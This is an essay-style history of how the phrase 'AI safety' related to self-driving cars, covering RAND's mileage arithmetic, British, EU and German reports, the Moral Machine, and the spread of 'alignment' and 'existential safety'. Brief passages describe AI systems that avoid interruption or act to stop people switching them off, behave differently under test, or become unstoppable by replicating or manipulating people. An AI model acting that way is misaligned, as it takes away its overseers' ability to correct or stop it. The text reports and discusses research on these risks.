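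Machine learning did come up in the third project. On 2 July 2019, eleven companies, including Audi, Baidu, BMW, Intel and Volkswagen, published a 146-page paper, "Safety First for Automated Driving". VentureBeat, a technology news site, noted that Waymo (formerly Google's car project), GM's Cruise and Tesla had not taken part. The paper set out twelve principles on matters such as handing control to and from a driver, recording data and behaving predictably in traffic. The companies aimed for a "positive risk balance", meaning that the cars should on the whole cause less harm than human drivers do.

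They also supported a standard that the International Organization for Standardization was developing on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers harm that happens even though every part works correctly, for example when the software misreads a road sign. Traditional safety engineering was mostly about parts that fail, so the standard brought car engineers closer to the accidents Amodei and colleagues had described, although the intended behaviour was still not in dispute.

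*Safety for Automated Driving* (2019), a set of slides on the paper from that December, recommends treating machine learning algorithms as a software component. Engineers would define the component's task, then specify, develop, evaluate, deploy and monitor the component, producing evidence for the safety case at each step. The procedure is the same as for the blade guard, with a neural network in place of the switch, though the companies admitted that the parts based on machine learning would need "new validation methods".

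The slides also describe how a car should fail safely when a fault makes it dangerous to switch the system off. The car has to keep driving safely for a limited time until it reaches a "minimal risk condition". Car engineers thus had a practical answer to what a machine should do when doing nothing is harmful, though only for machines whose safe resting state is already known.

None of the three projects had "AI" in its name or stated purpose. Intel's press release for the July paper, *Automotive and Mobility Industry Leaders Publish First-of-its-Kind Framework for Safe Automated Driving*, used the terms "safe automated driving" and "safety by design". David Lanyi, who was in charge of machine learning methods at the parts maker Continental, presented the paper in Budapest that September. Even his slides, *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Lanyi and Syguda, 2019), tied a complete safety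 case to a particular product and the conditions it would drive in, and contained no claim about AI in general.

The car industry had little need for the phrase "AI safety". It already had a regulator, standards and a long-established meaning of "safety", and a company trying to reassure nervous passengers would gain nothing by bringing up AI. The people who connected "AI safety" with cars were mostly outsiders, such as government officials, conference organisers and AI researchers. Some people from the industry took part, including the Uber and ZF engineers who spoke at Carnegie Mellon. Public statements are also a poor guide to how engineers talked among themselves. But if cars had been the default meaning of "AI safety", carmakers would have been the obvious people to use the phrase.

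### A target measured in miles

Outsiders had good reasons to look to cars, and one was that road safety comes with a number. The White House used about one death per 100 million miles as its benchmark. In April 2016, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, had worked out what it would take to show that a self-driving car meets it. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used the 2013 figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Their simplest case assumes that the cars never kill anyone during the test:

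1. Call the death rate per mile F. For human drivers, F = 1.09 / 100,000,000 = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is R = 1 − F.
2. If each mile carries the same risk independently of the others, the chance of getting through n miles without a death is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ.
3. Suppose the cars are exactly as dangerous as human drivers. They could still complete n miles without a death by luck, with probability Rⁿ. To be 95% confident that they are no worse than people, the testers need n to be large enough that this luck has a probability of only 5%, so Rⁿ = 0.05. If the cars are more dangerous than people, such luck is even less likely.
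4. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(R) = ln(0.05), so n = ln(0.05) / ln(R). For any confidence level C, the formula is n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).
5. For a very small F, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F. So n = −ln(0.05) / F = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), which is about 275 million miles.

The 3.00 is the number of deaths human drivers would be involved in, on average, over 275 million miles. When the average is three, no deaths occur about 5% of the time by chance. If one death occurred during the test, the same reasoning would require about 435 million miles.

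A fleet of 100 cars driving 25 miles per hour day and night would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. By 2015, Google had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, under 0.5 per cent of that distance.

The test takes less driving for events that happen more often, and much more to show that the cars are better than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distances below. The distances in the last column allow a one-in-five chance of missing a real improvement.

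| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any such event, to show the cars are no worse | Miles to show the cars are 20% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. If they were only 5% safer than people, demonstrating it would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years. Safer cars cause fewer deaths, so their death rate takes longer to measure. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the cars, and would also need simulations, tests of particular scenarios and small pilot schemes. They expected some uncertainty to remain even then, and recommended that regulators revise the rules as evidence came in.

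The human rate itself changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars improved, and by Strickland's figures deaths rose again in early 2016. Many crashes and injuries also go unreported. If testers treat the human rate as an estimate, they need even more miles.

Uber's self-driving division asked RAND for help measuring the safety of automated vehicles in the summer of 2017, less than a year before its test car killed Elaine Herzberg. The resulting report, *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018), found that "no standard definition exists" of safety for automated vehicles and defined it as eliminating, minimising or managing harm to the public. It also warned against comparing cars that drive only in certain places and weather with human drivers everywhere. A car that stays on dry suburban streets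 should have to beat the record of human drivers in those conditions.

Because deaths are so rare, they recommended that companies also count "leading measures", which are more common events associated with crashes, such as traffic violations and occasions when a person has to take over. A good measure has to be valid, feasible, reliable and hard to manipulate. The last condition guards against companies improving the measure without improving the car, a human version of reward hacking. For example, a firm could reduce the number of takeovers by telling its operators to intervene less often, which would make its tests more dangerous.

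### Why the calculation does not carry over

The calculation requires a unit of exposure, a human baseline and agreement on what counts as harm. None of these exists in a usable form for a general-purpose model, which can write software, give medical advice and keep somebody company.

A car's odometer measures its exposure in miles. A developer could measure a model's exposure in messages, conversations, users or hours of work, and the choice changes the rate of harm. If one message in 100,000 does harm and the average conversation has ten messages, about one conversation in 10,000 does harm. There is also no typical message, since a user may ask for a recipe in one and for a change to the software that runs a power station in the next. Miles differ too, but testers can sort them by road, weather and time of day.

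A chatbot as a whole has no human baseline because nobody does the same job. A baseline often exists for a single task, so a hospital can compare a program that reads scans with radiologists reading the same scans. Evaluating the whole model would require a baseline for each use and knowledge of how often people chose each one, and users keep finding new uses. Comparison with humans therefore suits medicine about as well as transport, the two fields in the Partnership's founding statement, but suits a chatbot badly.

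A death on the road is easy to recognise, and the death rate for human drivers includes every death, whoever was at fault. Outside transport, people often disagree about whether an AI system caused harm. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, looked back on eight years of work on the incident database and gave three examples: a facial recognition system that mistook the text on a pedestrian's shirt for a number plate, a chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide, and fake faces that got past a bank's identity checks. He called them "profoundly different events" with different causes. Adding them together would not give a meaningful rate.

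The database also records failures but not how often people use the systems without trouble, so it can't be used to calculate failure rates. If it contains more policing cases one year than the year before, the systems may have become worse, more police forces may have bought them, or reporters may have taken more interest. Companies have the usage figures, but McGregor found that they were reluctant even to record harms, because injured people could use the records against them in court.

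The arithmetic is least useful for the disasters that worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky. If developers counted years instead of miles, ten years without a catastrophe would let them be 95% confident only that catastrophes happen less often than about three times a decade. That would be useless to anyone who thinks one is too many. The calculation also holds only if the system stays the same for all ten years and behaves in the test as it does in ordinary use. A car maker that updates its software every few weeks already has trouble meeting the first condition. DeepMind's researchers had built one of their grid games around the second.

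## Government reports in Britain, Germany and the European Union, 2016–2020

In 2016, American officials used cars to discuss regulation and a cleaning robot to explain AI safety. Over the next four years, European legislators and advisers wrote their own reports, most of which used cars more narrowly, to work out who should pay when a machine hurts somebody. Germany also appointed a commission to write ethical rules specifically for self-driving cars.

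### Britain

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on 12 October 2016, the same day the White House report came out. The committee opened its chapter on ethics and law with the heading "Safety and Control". Its first concern was verification, which means checking that a system works as intended and does nothing unwanted, whether by accident or through malice. Witnesses warned that engineers had no established way to verify a system that goes on learning after its release. Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, told the committee that his field had put slightly better performance at tasks such as classifying images ahead of understanding how the programs reached their answers.

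The committee's two examples of progress both dated from June 2016, and neither was about cars. In the first, DeepMind and Oxford researchers, including Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, were working on a "kill switch", code that would let people interrupt an AI system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid the interruptions. The second was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used a cleaning robot as its example and which the committee described as a paper on "potential AI safety challenges". When British MPs used "AI safety" without a qualifier, they were therefore referring to this kind of research.

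Driverless cars came up a few pages later, under accountability and liability. The committee observed that people had mostly discussed these questions in connection with cars and autonomous weapons. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, pointed out that a car might cause one kind of harm to avoid another, and that the maker, the software developers or the owner might then be liable. It saw a drawback in leaving the matter to the courts, which develop the law only after something has gone wrong.

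The British government proposed extending compulsory motor insurance to cover motorists who had handed full control to the car. Courts would then apply the existing law on defective products and negligence to decide who was responsible. Parliament passed a version of this in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, under which the insurer pays the victim first and can recover the money from whoever else is liable.

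MPs did hear from people who worried about much more capable machines. *Oral evidence* (2016), from the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, lists a joint written submission from the Future of Humanity Institute, CSER, the Future of Life Institute and the Global Priorities Project. The committee also repeated a warning by Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake. But its citations of Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute were about the unexplained moves of DeepMind's Go-playing program, the privacy of medical records, and who should help to govern AI.

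The committee gave verification, transparency, bias and privacy about a page each, after a whole chapter on jobs and skills. The Oxford Martin School (2016), whose researchers had given evidence, said the report stressed transparency, lack of bias and accountability.

The House of Lords examined cars and AI in separate committees. Its science committee had already reported on connected and autonomous vehicles, and in a debate on that report a speaker went through the claims that such cars would improve mobility, road safety, freight costs and trade (Parallel Parliament, 2017). In June 2017 another committee took on AI, with a remit to consider its "economic, ethical and social implications" (House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, *AI in the UK*, 2018). It ordered its report to be printed on 13 March 2018, five days before Elaine Herzberg's death, and published it on 16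 April.

Inside Privacy's *Covington Artificial Intelligence Update*, a law firm's summary, counted evidence from 280 witnesses and described five principles for an AI code as central to the Lords report: AI should serve the common good; it should be intelligible and fair; it should respect people's privacy and data; everybody should have the education to flourish alongside it; and nobody should give it the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people. The last principle comes nearest to safety, but it fits weapons and fraud better than a car that fails to see a pedestrian. The Lords also asked the Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law, to consider whether existing liability rules were adequate for accidents.

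Other lawyers who wrote about the report did not discuss cars either. JD Supra's *Cross-sector code of conduct for AI* listed bias, intelligibility, funding, education and risk mitigation, and barnoldlaw's *UK Artificial Intelligence* (2018) picked out the transfer of patient records from a London hospital trust to Google's parent company. SCL's *AI*, written for the Society for Computers and Law by a member of the Lords committee, began with Elon Musk's remark that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons and Hawking's that it could end the human race. He presented these remarks as the public mood in which the committee had worked. The committee's five principles do not address machines that people can no longer control.

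### The European Parliament and its robots

In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, wrote the first draft of the Parliament's position, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016). Two of its recitals, the opening clauses that give the reasons for a legal text, concerned safety in different senses. One was about physical safety when a robot's code "proves fallible" or somebody hacks it, and it mentioned cars, drones, care robots and police robots. The other was about the possibility that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades, which could threaten humanity's ability to control its own creation and "to ensure the survival of the species".

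Neither recital reached the final text in that form. Parltrack's record of amendments, *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)*, includes a proposal to replace "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective" while keeping the warning about survival. The committee's version, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), kept only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term and dropped the recital on physical safety.

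The full Parliament adopted that wording on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*. In the resolution itself, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), members also asked for research into possible long-term risks and wanted people to have control over intelligent machines "at all times".

In its 2017 resolution on civil law rules on robotics, the European Parliament discussed safety mostly in terms of technical standards, consumer protection and trials on public roads. It considered the car industry "in most urgent need" of common rules, partly for the sake of competitiveness, and wanted realistic figures for how long a driver takes to resume control without warning. Its proposed definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", which excluded programs without a body.

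Liability took up much more of the resolution. A pedestrian whom a driverless car had injured could already sue its maker under a 1985 European directive on defective products, but she would have to prove that she had suffered damage, that the car was defective and that the defect had caused the damage. That is difficult if the car learned its behaviour from experience and nobody can point to a faulty part. Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to choose between two other approaches:

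- Under **strict liability**, she would have to show only that the car's harmful behaviour had caused her injury.
- Under **risk management**, the law would look for the person best able to reduce the risk and deal with the consequences, whether or not that person had been careless.

Members also used cars as a model for compensation law, though not for engineering. They suggested compulsory insurance for robots, "as is already the case, for instance, with cars", and a fund to compensate victims of uninsured ones. They noted that motor insurance covers drivers' mistakes, while robot insurance would have to cover everybody in the chain from programmer to owner. In the long run, they wrote, the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they did.

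Parliament disagreed more about jobs than about safety. Delvaux's draft recommended seriously considering a basic income, and the committee's version raised a possible tax on work done by robots, but the adopted text included neither. EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) quoted Delvaux as disappointed that a coalition of right-wing and centrist parties had refused to consider possible harm to the job market.

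### Germany's twenty rules

Alexander Dobrindt, Germany's transport minister, appointed an Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it, and its 14 members included philosophers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, the president of the motoring organisation ADAC, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission published 20 rules in June 2017.

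The commission began with ordinary crash prevention. It said the main purpose of automated driving was to make roads safer for everybody, and that the state should license it only if it promised to cause less harm than human drivers, a "positive balance of risks". Carmakers adopted nearly the same phrase in their 2019 paper on safe automated driving. The commission also said engineers had to design cars so that critical situations did not arise, if necessary by limiting the cars to roads they could handle or by improving brakes, sensors and the roads themselves.

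Three rules dealt with crashes that nobody could prevent:

- **Rule 7** puts human life above animals and property. A car must accept damage to either if this prevents an injury to a person.
- **Rule 8** holds that engineers cannot program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may decide that he is not to blame. It reaches that judgement afterwards and from the details of the case, which a programmer cannot know years in advance.
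- **Rule 9** forbids any distinction between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, and sacrificing people who had no part in creating the risk.

Rule 9 also allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, which seems to contradict the ban on offsetting. The difference is when the decision is made. If a maker sets all its cars to respond to danger in the way that injures fewest people, nobody yet knows who the victims will be, and every road user is safer. But a car that compares three people in front of it with one person beside it treats that one person's death as acceptable for the sake of the others. The Constitutional Court had rejected that reasoning in 2006, when it struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner with passengers on board.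 The distinction is hard to maintain in software, because a general instruction to injure fewer people will eventually require the same comparison, and the commission acknowledged that it had not fully agreed on the question.

The other rules are more like regulations. They shift responsibility from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and the authorities, and apply ordinary product liability, so manufacturers must monitor and improve cars they have already sold. Owners and users decide who gets their data. A car must almost never need to hand over control abruptly, and in an emergency it must reach a safe condition without human help. Systems that learn while driving are acceptable only if they make driving safer and meet the safety requirements for controlling the vehicle. None of the rules deals with AI outside transport.

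### Whom to hit

Only a few of Germany's rules were about choosing victims, but the public knew that question best. In 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had launched the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whether a self-driving car whose brakes have failed should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Each session has 13 cases, and the groups vary by number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and by whether they are people or pets, passengers or pedestrians, and crossing legally or illegally.

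Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected about 40 million decisions, in ten languages, from 233 countries and territories, and reported the results in Nature, in *The Moral Machine Experiment*. Because the website combined the features at random, they could estimate how much each one changed a group's chance of survival. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. Since one side always dies, the young survived roughly three times out of four in a choice between the two.

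Awad and colleagues sorted countries into three broad groups, Western, Eastern and Southern, and found a much weaker preference for the young in the Eastern group. They also compared the answers with Germany's rules. Most visitors agreed with the commission that people come before animals, but its ban on distinctions by age contradicted one of their strongest preferences. The researchers did not think governments had to follow the public on these questions, but they thought officials should know they might have to explain their decisions.

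Visitors chose to take part, and they were disproportionately young, male and educated, so the 40 million decisions don't represent world opinion. The design also didn't let people choose to treat the two sides equally. When Bigman and Gray (2020) offered that option in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, most people took it if the sides differed by features such as age or sex. That is close to Rule 9, which suggests that some of the conflict between Germany's lawyers and the public came from a question that forced people to discriminate.

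Other critics also doubted that the question mattered much, as the blog post *Yikes* had in 2016. De Freitas, Anthony and colleagues (2020) argued in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* that real dilemmas are rare and hard for a car to detect and act on. A car with enough information and control to choose its victim could usually have slowed down earlier. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, thought the ethical problems of everyday driving were more important, such as how fast to approach a crossing with a poor view. Cars make such decisions constantly, and a small change in the rule affects many people.

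The crashes that killed Joshua Brown and Elaine Herzberg support the critics, because neither car faced a choice between victims. Awad and colleagues conceded that it was technologically unrealistic to treat their characters' identities and fates as certain. The Moral Machine also has no questions about the oversight failures that the NTSB found at Uber.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019), three of Awad's co-authors, defended the survey with a better argument than the brake failure. They pointed out that a car overtaking a cyclist has to choose how much room to leave, and that more room for the cyclist may mean less distance from an oncoming lorry. No single manoeuvre looks like a dilemma, but across millions of cars the setting affects how many cyclists and how many passengers die. They compared it to bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some cars, which protect the vehicle at the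 expense of pedestrians and which the EU had restricted. Regulators therefore do have to consider how risk is distributed, though they would use accident statistics rather than ask whether a doctor deserves to live more than a criminal. In 2020 a separate group of experts advising the European Commission took much the same view and recommended that the makers of automated cars reduce the greater danger to cyclists and pedestrians.

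### "Trustworthy AI" and the White Paper

The EU's general work on AI had much less to do with cars. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission appointed in 2018, published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines* that December. The draft took account of an analysis of six earlier lists of principles, including the Lords' five principles, the Partnership on AI's tenets and a set drawn up under the Future of Life Institute. Safety was one of ten requirements, along with privacy, non-discrimination and transparency, all listed alphabetically to show that they were equally important. The group counted psychological, financial and social harm as well as physical harm. To explain accountability, it gave the example of a system that misreads a claim for medicine and wrongly refuses to pay.

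The group's members openly disagreed about advanced AI. The draft's passage on "potential longer-term concerns" opens with a note that it had proved "highly controversial" among them. In a footnote, they considered general AI that designs its own successors and might "lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had carefully built those values in. MIRI had made the same argument in nearly the same words. The group acknowledged that such events were very unlikely but could do very great harm.

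The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) records that more than 500 comments were received before the final version. The final version merged safety and robustness into one of seven requirements. Under this requirement, a system should have a fallback plan, such as switching from a statistical method to fixed rules or asking a human operator before it continues. The final version kept the long-term concerns in a shorter passage that called for regular reassessment. A new footnote replaced the one on losing alignment. It listed general AI and superintelligence as examples some people would give, and added that many others thought them unrealistic.

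The European Commission's own policy paper, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published the same day, said in its first sentence that AI could "make cars safer".

Self-driving cars appeared again as a hazard in the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* of February 2020, which set out options for a law. The Commission divided the dangers of AI into risks to fundamental rights and risks to safety, and discussed rights first. Its example of a risk to rights was facial analysis software that made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. For safety, it gave the example of an autonomous car that wrongly identifies an object on the road and causes an accident.

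The Commission proposed strict rules only for high-risk uses of AI. To qualify, a use normally had to be dangerous in itself and belong to a risky sector, such as healthcare, transport or energy. A hospital's appointment system would not normally be dangerous enough. Recruitment and identifying people at a distance by their faces or bodies would always count as high-risk, whatever the sector. Both exceptions protect people from discrimination or surveillance rather than injury. The White Paper does not discuss AI that might escape human control.

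### Safety as a property of products

These governments mostly regulated AI as a component of other products. If the component made a car, a drone or a surgical robot dangerous, the rules for that product applied, and if somebody got hurt, liability law determined who paid. American officials had taken much the same approach when they began with products the law already covered. Its advantage was that officials could act at once, using existing inspectors, insurers and courts.

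Cars fit this approach better than almost anything else that uses AI. Each has a registered owner, a known maker, compulsory insurance and, after a crash, an identifiable victim. It was natural for Parliament to start from motor insurance, and for the Commission to illustrate a safety risk with a self-driving car misreading the road. But relying on cars as the example also narrowed the meaning of safety to physical injury, so officials treated unfair loan decisions and leaked medical records as matters of rights, ethics or data protection, which often received more attention than safety did.

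The Commission noticed some of the gaps. General product safety law covered products but not services, so in principle it excluded medical or financial services based on AI. It also focused on dangers present when a product went on sale, although software changes with every update. The 1985 directive allowed a maker to avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a tempting defence for a company whose system had learned something unexpected. The EU AI Act later tried to close several of these gaps.

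Very advanced AI had no obvious place in the scheme. It was not yet a product, so it had no maker to license and no victims to compensate, and it appeared in recitals, footnotes and requests for research. Liability would have been a weak protection against it in any case, because the threat of damages deters a company only if somebody would survive to sue and the company could afford to pay, and Delvaux's deleted recital had been about a case in which neither might be true.

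## Why researchers on existential risk turned to "alignment" and other names

Between 2014 and 2020, researchers who feared that very advanced AI could destroy humanity changed the name of their subject several times. "Friendly AI" and "the control problem" gave way to "alignment", and some people preferred "AGI safety" or "existential safety". Some of these researchers complained that the public kept taking them for car engineers, but "alignment", the most successful of the new names, came into use too early for that confusion to explain its origin.

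### Where "alignment" came from

The word appears in Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*, an essay for the website Edge dated 14 November 2014. Russell argued that AI researchers had worked hard on machines that maximize an objective but had treated the choice of objective as somebody else's problem. If the objective is not "well aligned with human values", a machine that maximizes it better will still make stupid decisions. His example was the paperclip machine, and he accepted that such a mismatch could end the human species. But he applied the term to cars from the start, giving as a "much more immediate reason" for research on value alignment that domestic robots and self-driving cars would need to share many human values. In slides for a talk, he wrote that people need value alignment "even for subintelligent systems".

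Russell suggested that machines could learn values by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning would learn that the owner values coffee in the morning, without coming to value coffee for itself. People are inconsistent and weak-willed, so the robot would sometimes infer the wrong values. Russell therefore wanted machines to start out very uncertain about human values, avoid risk, and consult people at length before doing anything serious. A car could learn in the same way how much room drivers like to leave a cyclist, but it would seldom have time to consult people before acting.

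MIRI adopted the word within the same few weeks. In the online discussion *When was the term "AI alignment" coined*, a MIRI staff member recalled that drafts of its research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but used "aligned AI" by 20 November. The staff member thought Russell had suggested the term to MIRI that year, but Russell told another contributor at an event that he had not coined it. MIRI left out "value" because it regarded learning human values as only one part of the problem. Its agenda, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", applied "aligned" to a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. This definition excluded cars only because it covered no machine that then existed. "AI safety" became common over the next two years, so MIRI was hardly reacting to confusion about that term.

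Yudkowsky gave further reasons in an article he began in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The article first called the field "value alignment theory" and later "AI alignment theory". He thought "control problem" sounded adversarial, like wrestling with a rocket that was already pointing the wrong way. He objected that "AI safety" made good behaviour sound like an extra, and wrote that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for building bridges that don't fall down. A safety engineer would agree that safety is not an extra, since the rules for the blade guard require engineers to settle what safety demands before they design the electronics. But safety engineering is a separate discipline, partly because designers overlook hazards in their own work.

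Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, was writing in 2016 about "AI control", by which he meant making sure that AI systems do not competently pursue the wrong thing. He switched to "alignment" in 2017 and renamed his blog. He later explained, without mentioning cars, that he did so because Rob Bensinger and others at MIRI had proposed the term as a synonym for Bostrom's control problem.

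Christiano then gave the word a narrower meaning, under which an AI is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. An assistant that buys apples because it doesn't know its operator prefers oranges is aligned but mistaken. Learning more about the operator's tastes would make it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. On this definition, most car crashes are not alignment failures. Uber's software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, which was a failure of ability. A car would be misaligned if its designers had rewarded only speed and it drove accordingly. Christiano's definition leaves out most of what car engineers work on, but he meant it to separate a machine's motives from its competence. He thought Yudkowsky's definition, which covered all research on getting good outcomes from advanced AI, was so broad that almost any AI researcher could claim to be doing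 alignment.

*Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety"*, another online discussion, has a chronology by a contributor called davidad. He found "value alignment" in a 2002 conference paper by Shapiro and Shachter, which hardly anybody had cited, and then followed the term's spread after 2017:

- **April 2018.** Rohin Shah used "alignment" in the name of a newsletter on the research.
- **July 2018.** The Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, adopted its name.
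- **April 2020.** Wikipedia's editors renamed a section on "motivation control" as "alignment".
- **October 2020.** Brian Christian published his book *The Alignment Problem*.

Davidad concluded that nearly everyone who now said "AI alignment", including teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, had got the term at least partly from MIRI. Russell later moved from "alignment" to "provably beneficial AI" and "the problem of control", which is in the subtitle of his 2019 book.

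### "Long-term safety" and "AGI safety"

Other researchers kept the word "safety" and added a qualifier such as "long-term". The distinction between "short-term" and "long-term" goes back at least to January 2015, when Russell and colleagues organised their research agenda around it and classed the problems with cars as short-term. Speakers who said "long-term" made clear to a mixed audience that they did not mean vehicles already on the road.

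In *Alignment and Safety, part one*, David Krueger, an AI researcher who works on existential risk, criticized the labels "near-term" and "long-term". He objected that they lumped research on fairness and accountability together with keeping cars from crashing, although the two fields had almost nothing to do with each other, and that they implied existential risk was far away. There was already reason to doubt that implication when the labels were popular. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) cited a 2016 survey that asked machine learning researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Averaged together, the answers gave a 50% chance within 45 years, but they also gave a 10% chance by 2025, only nine years after the survey, which is a poor fit for "long-term".

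"AGI safety" names the kind of machine, which avoids the question of dates. Researchers were using the term by about 2017, when *An intervention to shape policy dialogue* proposed talking about "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk". It was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people concerned about existential risk, and took its definition of an accident from Amodei and colleagues. A crash caused by a self-driving car's software would be a small accident, a robot cooking the cat when told to cook something for dinner would be a slightly stranger one, and the paperclip machine would be the largest. Sceptics could then agree that accidents were worth preventing and disagree only about how large they might get. An official who feared ridicule for bringing up superintelligence could put accidents on the agenda without explicitly mentioning the largest ones.

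The proposal used the car to lead people towards superintelligence by small steps. The replies are some of the clearest evidence of what researchers feared from this approach. One commenter pointed out that AI researchers asked about "accidents" might agree because they were thinking of "keeping self driving cars safe or something like that". Supporters would then be using agreement on a broad idea to defend a much more specific worry. Another commenter thought "accident" suggested a one-off departure from normal behaviour, whereas the danger was a system whose normal behaviour was destructive.

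A third commenter worried that computer science departments might relabel ordinary research as AI safety to attract funding, as chemists had done with nanotechnology in the 2000s, when funding for it was plentiful. "AI accidents" made this commenter think of robots crashing into things, which most robotics research could claim to prevent. Readers of a journal on AI safety would not know whether to expect "Robot mishaps or the alignment problem". The commenter therefore wanted separate names, "AI Safety" and "AGI Safety". The opposing argument was that funders tended to dislike work on AGI, so it would probably receive more money if it shared a category with research they already liked.

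Both sides accepted that the plain term "AI safety" included robots and cars, but they disagreed about whether this would help research on AGI or crowd it out. Their discussion is good evidence that they expected listeners to think of nearby physical machines, but weaker evidence that listeners did, since nobody reported a funder or official making that mistake.

### Existential safety

In June 2020 Critch and Krueger named the outcome they wanted to prevent, which was human extinction. They considered "AGI" and "superintelligence" too narrow. A virus can destroy a much larger organism without being more intelligent, because it only has to copy itself faster than the immune system can respond. An AI system might likewise become unstoppable by replicating quickly or manipulating people skillfully, without matching humans in everything else.

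Critch and Krueger used self-driving cars to explain how existential safety differed from AI safety. Present-day cars endanger individual lives but cannot threaten the species. A solution to a car's safety problems might help with more powerful systems if it generalizes, but one that stops working as systems improve could create a false sense of security. For example, switching off a malfunctioning machine works for simple machines, but not for a system that distributes a country's food or one that acts to prevent people from switching it off. Critch and Krueger also explained that their subject so often appeared in other terms because most research relevant to extinction is relevant to smaller problems too, and researchers usually explain it with those more concrete problems.

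Critch described the confusion over names in a Future of Life Institute podcast released on 16 September 2020. A blog post, *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), quotes him at length. He recalled that "AI safety" became respectable around 2015 and 2016, and that people who cared about extinction used it as a "euphemism". He wasn't sure this was a mistake, because before 2018 it had been hard to discuss bad outcomes from AI at all. But by 2020 he had heard many people say that self-driving car navigation "is not really AI safety". He asked what AI safety could be if it didn't include keeping AI-driven cars from crashing.

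Critch was therefore criticizing some people in his own community, not outsiders who took "AI safety" to mean cars. These people associated the phrase so strongly with extinction that they denied it covered cars, and he thought they were wrong. "Existential safety" gave them a term of their own and left "AI safety" for the whole subject. Critch explicitly defined AI safety as covering both self-driving cars and superintelligences in his November 2020 post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*.

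In the same post, Critch gave ten research areas scores out of 10 for how much they helped existential safety, and called the scores entirely subjective. Robustness to unfamiliar conditions, the problem that fits self-driving cars best, got 1. So did learning people's preferences, which is close to what Russell had first called value alignment. Making models easier to interpret and holding developers accountable each got 8. Critch scored robustness low because he thought companies would pay for it anyway, since they need it to sell products. He also thought companies release a product once it is reliable enough, so further research mostly leads to earlier releases.

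Christiano disagreed in the comments, arguing that if companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, then making reliability easier to achieve will also make the released products more reliable. Better sensors, for example, could give passengers either a safer car or the same car a year earlier. If Christiano is right, research on cars contributes more to existential safety than Critch's scores suggest.

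Critch also rejected "alignment" as a name for the whole problem. In the podcast, he compared AI systems to ordinary cars. Each person who drives to work benefits from the trip, but the pollution harms everybody. Similarly, many AI systems could each do exactly what their owners want and together ruin the world. Critch and Krueger therefore preferred "delegation", which can involve several people and machines at once, whereas it is unclear what it would mean to align one system with people who want different things.

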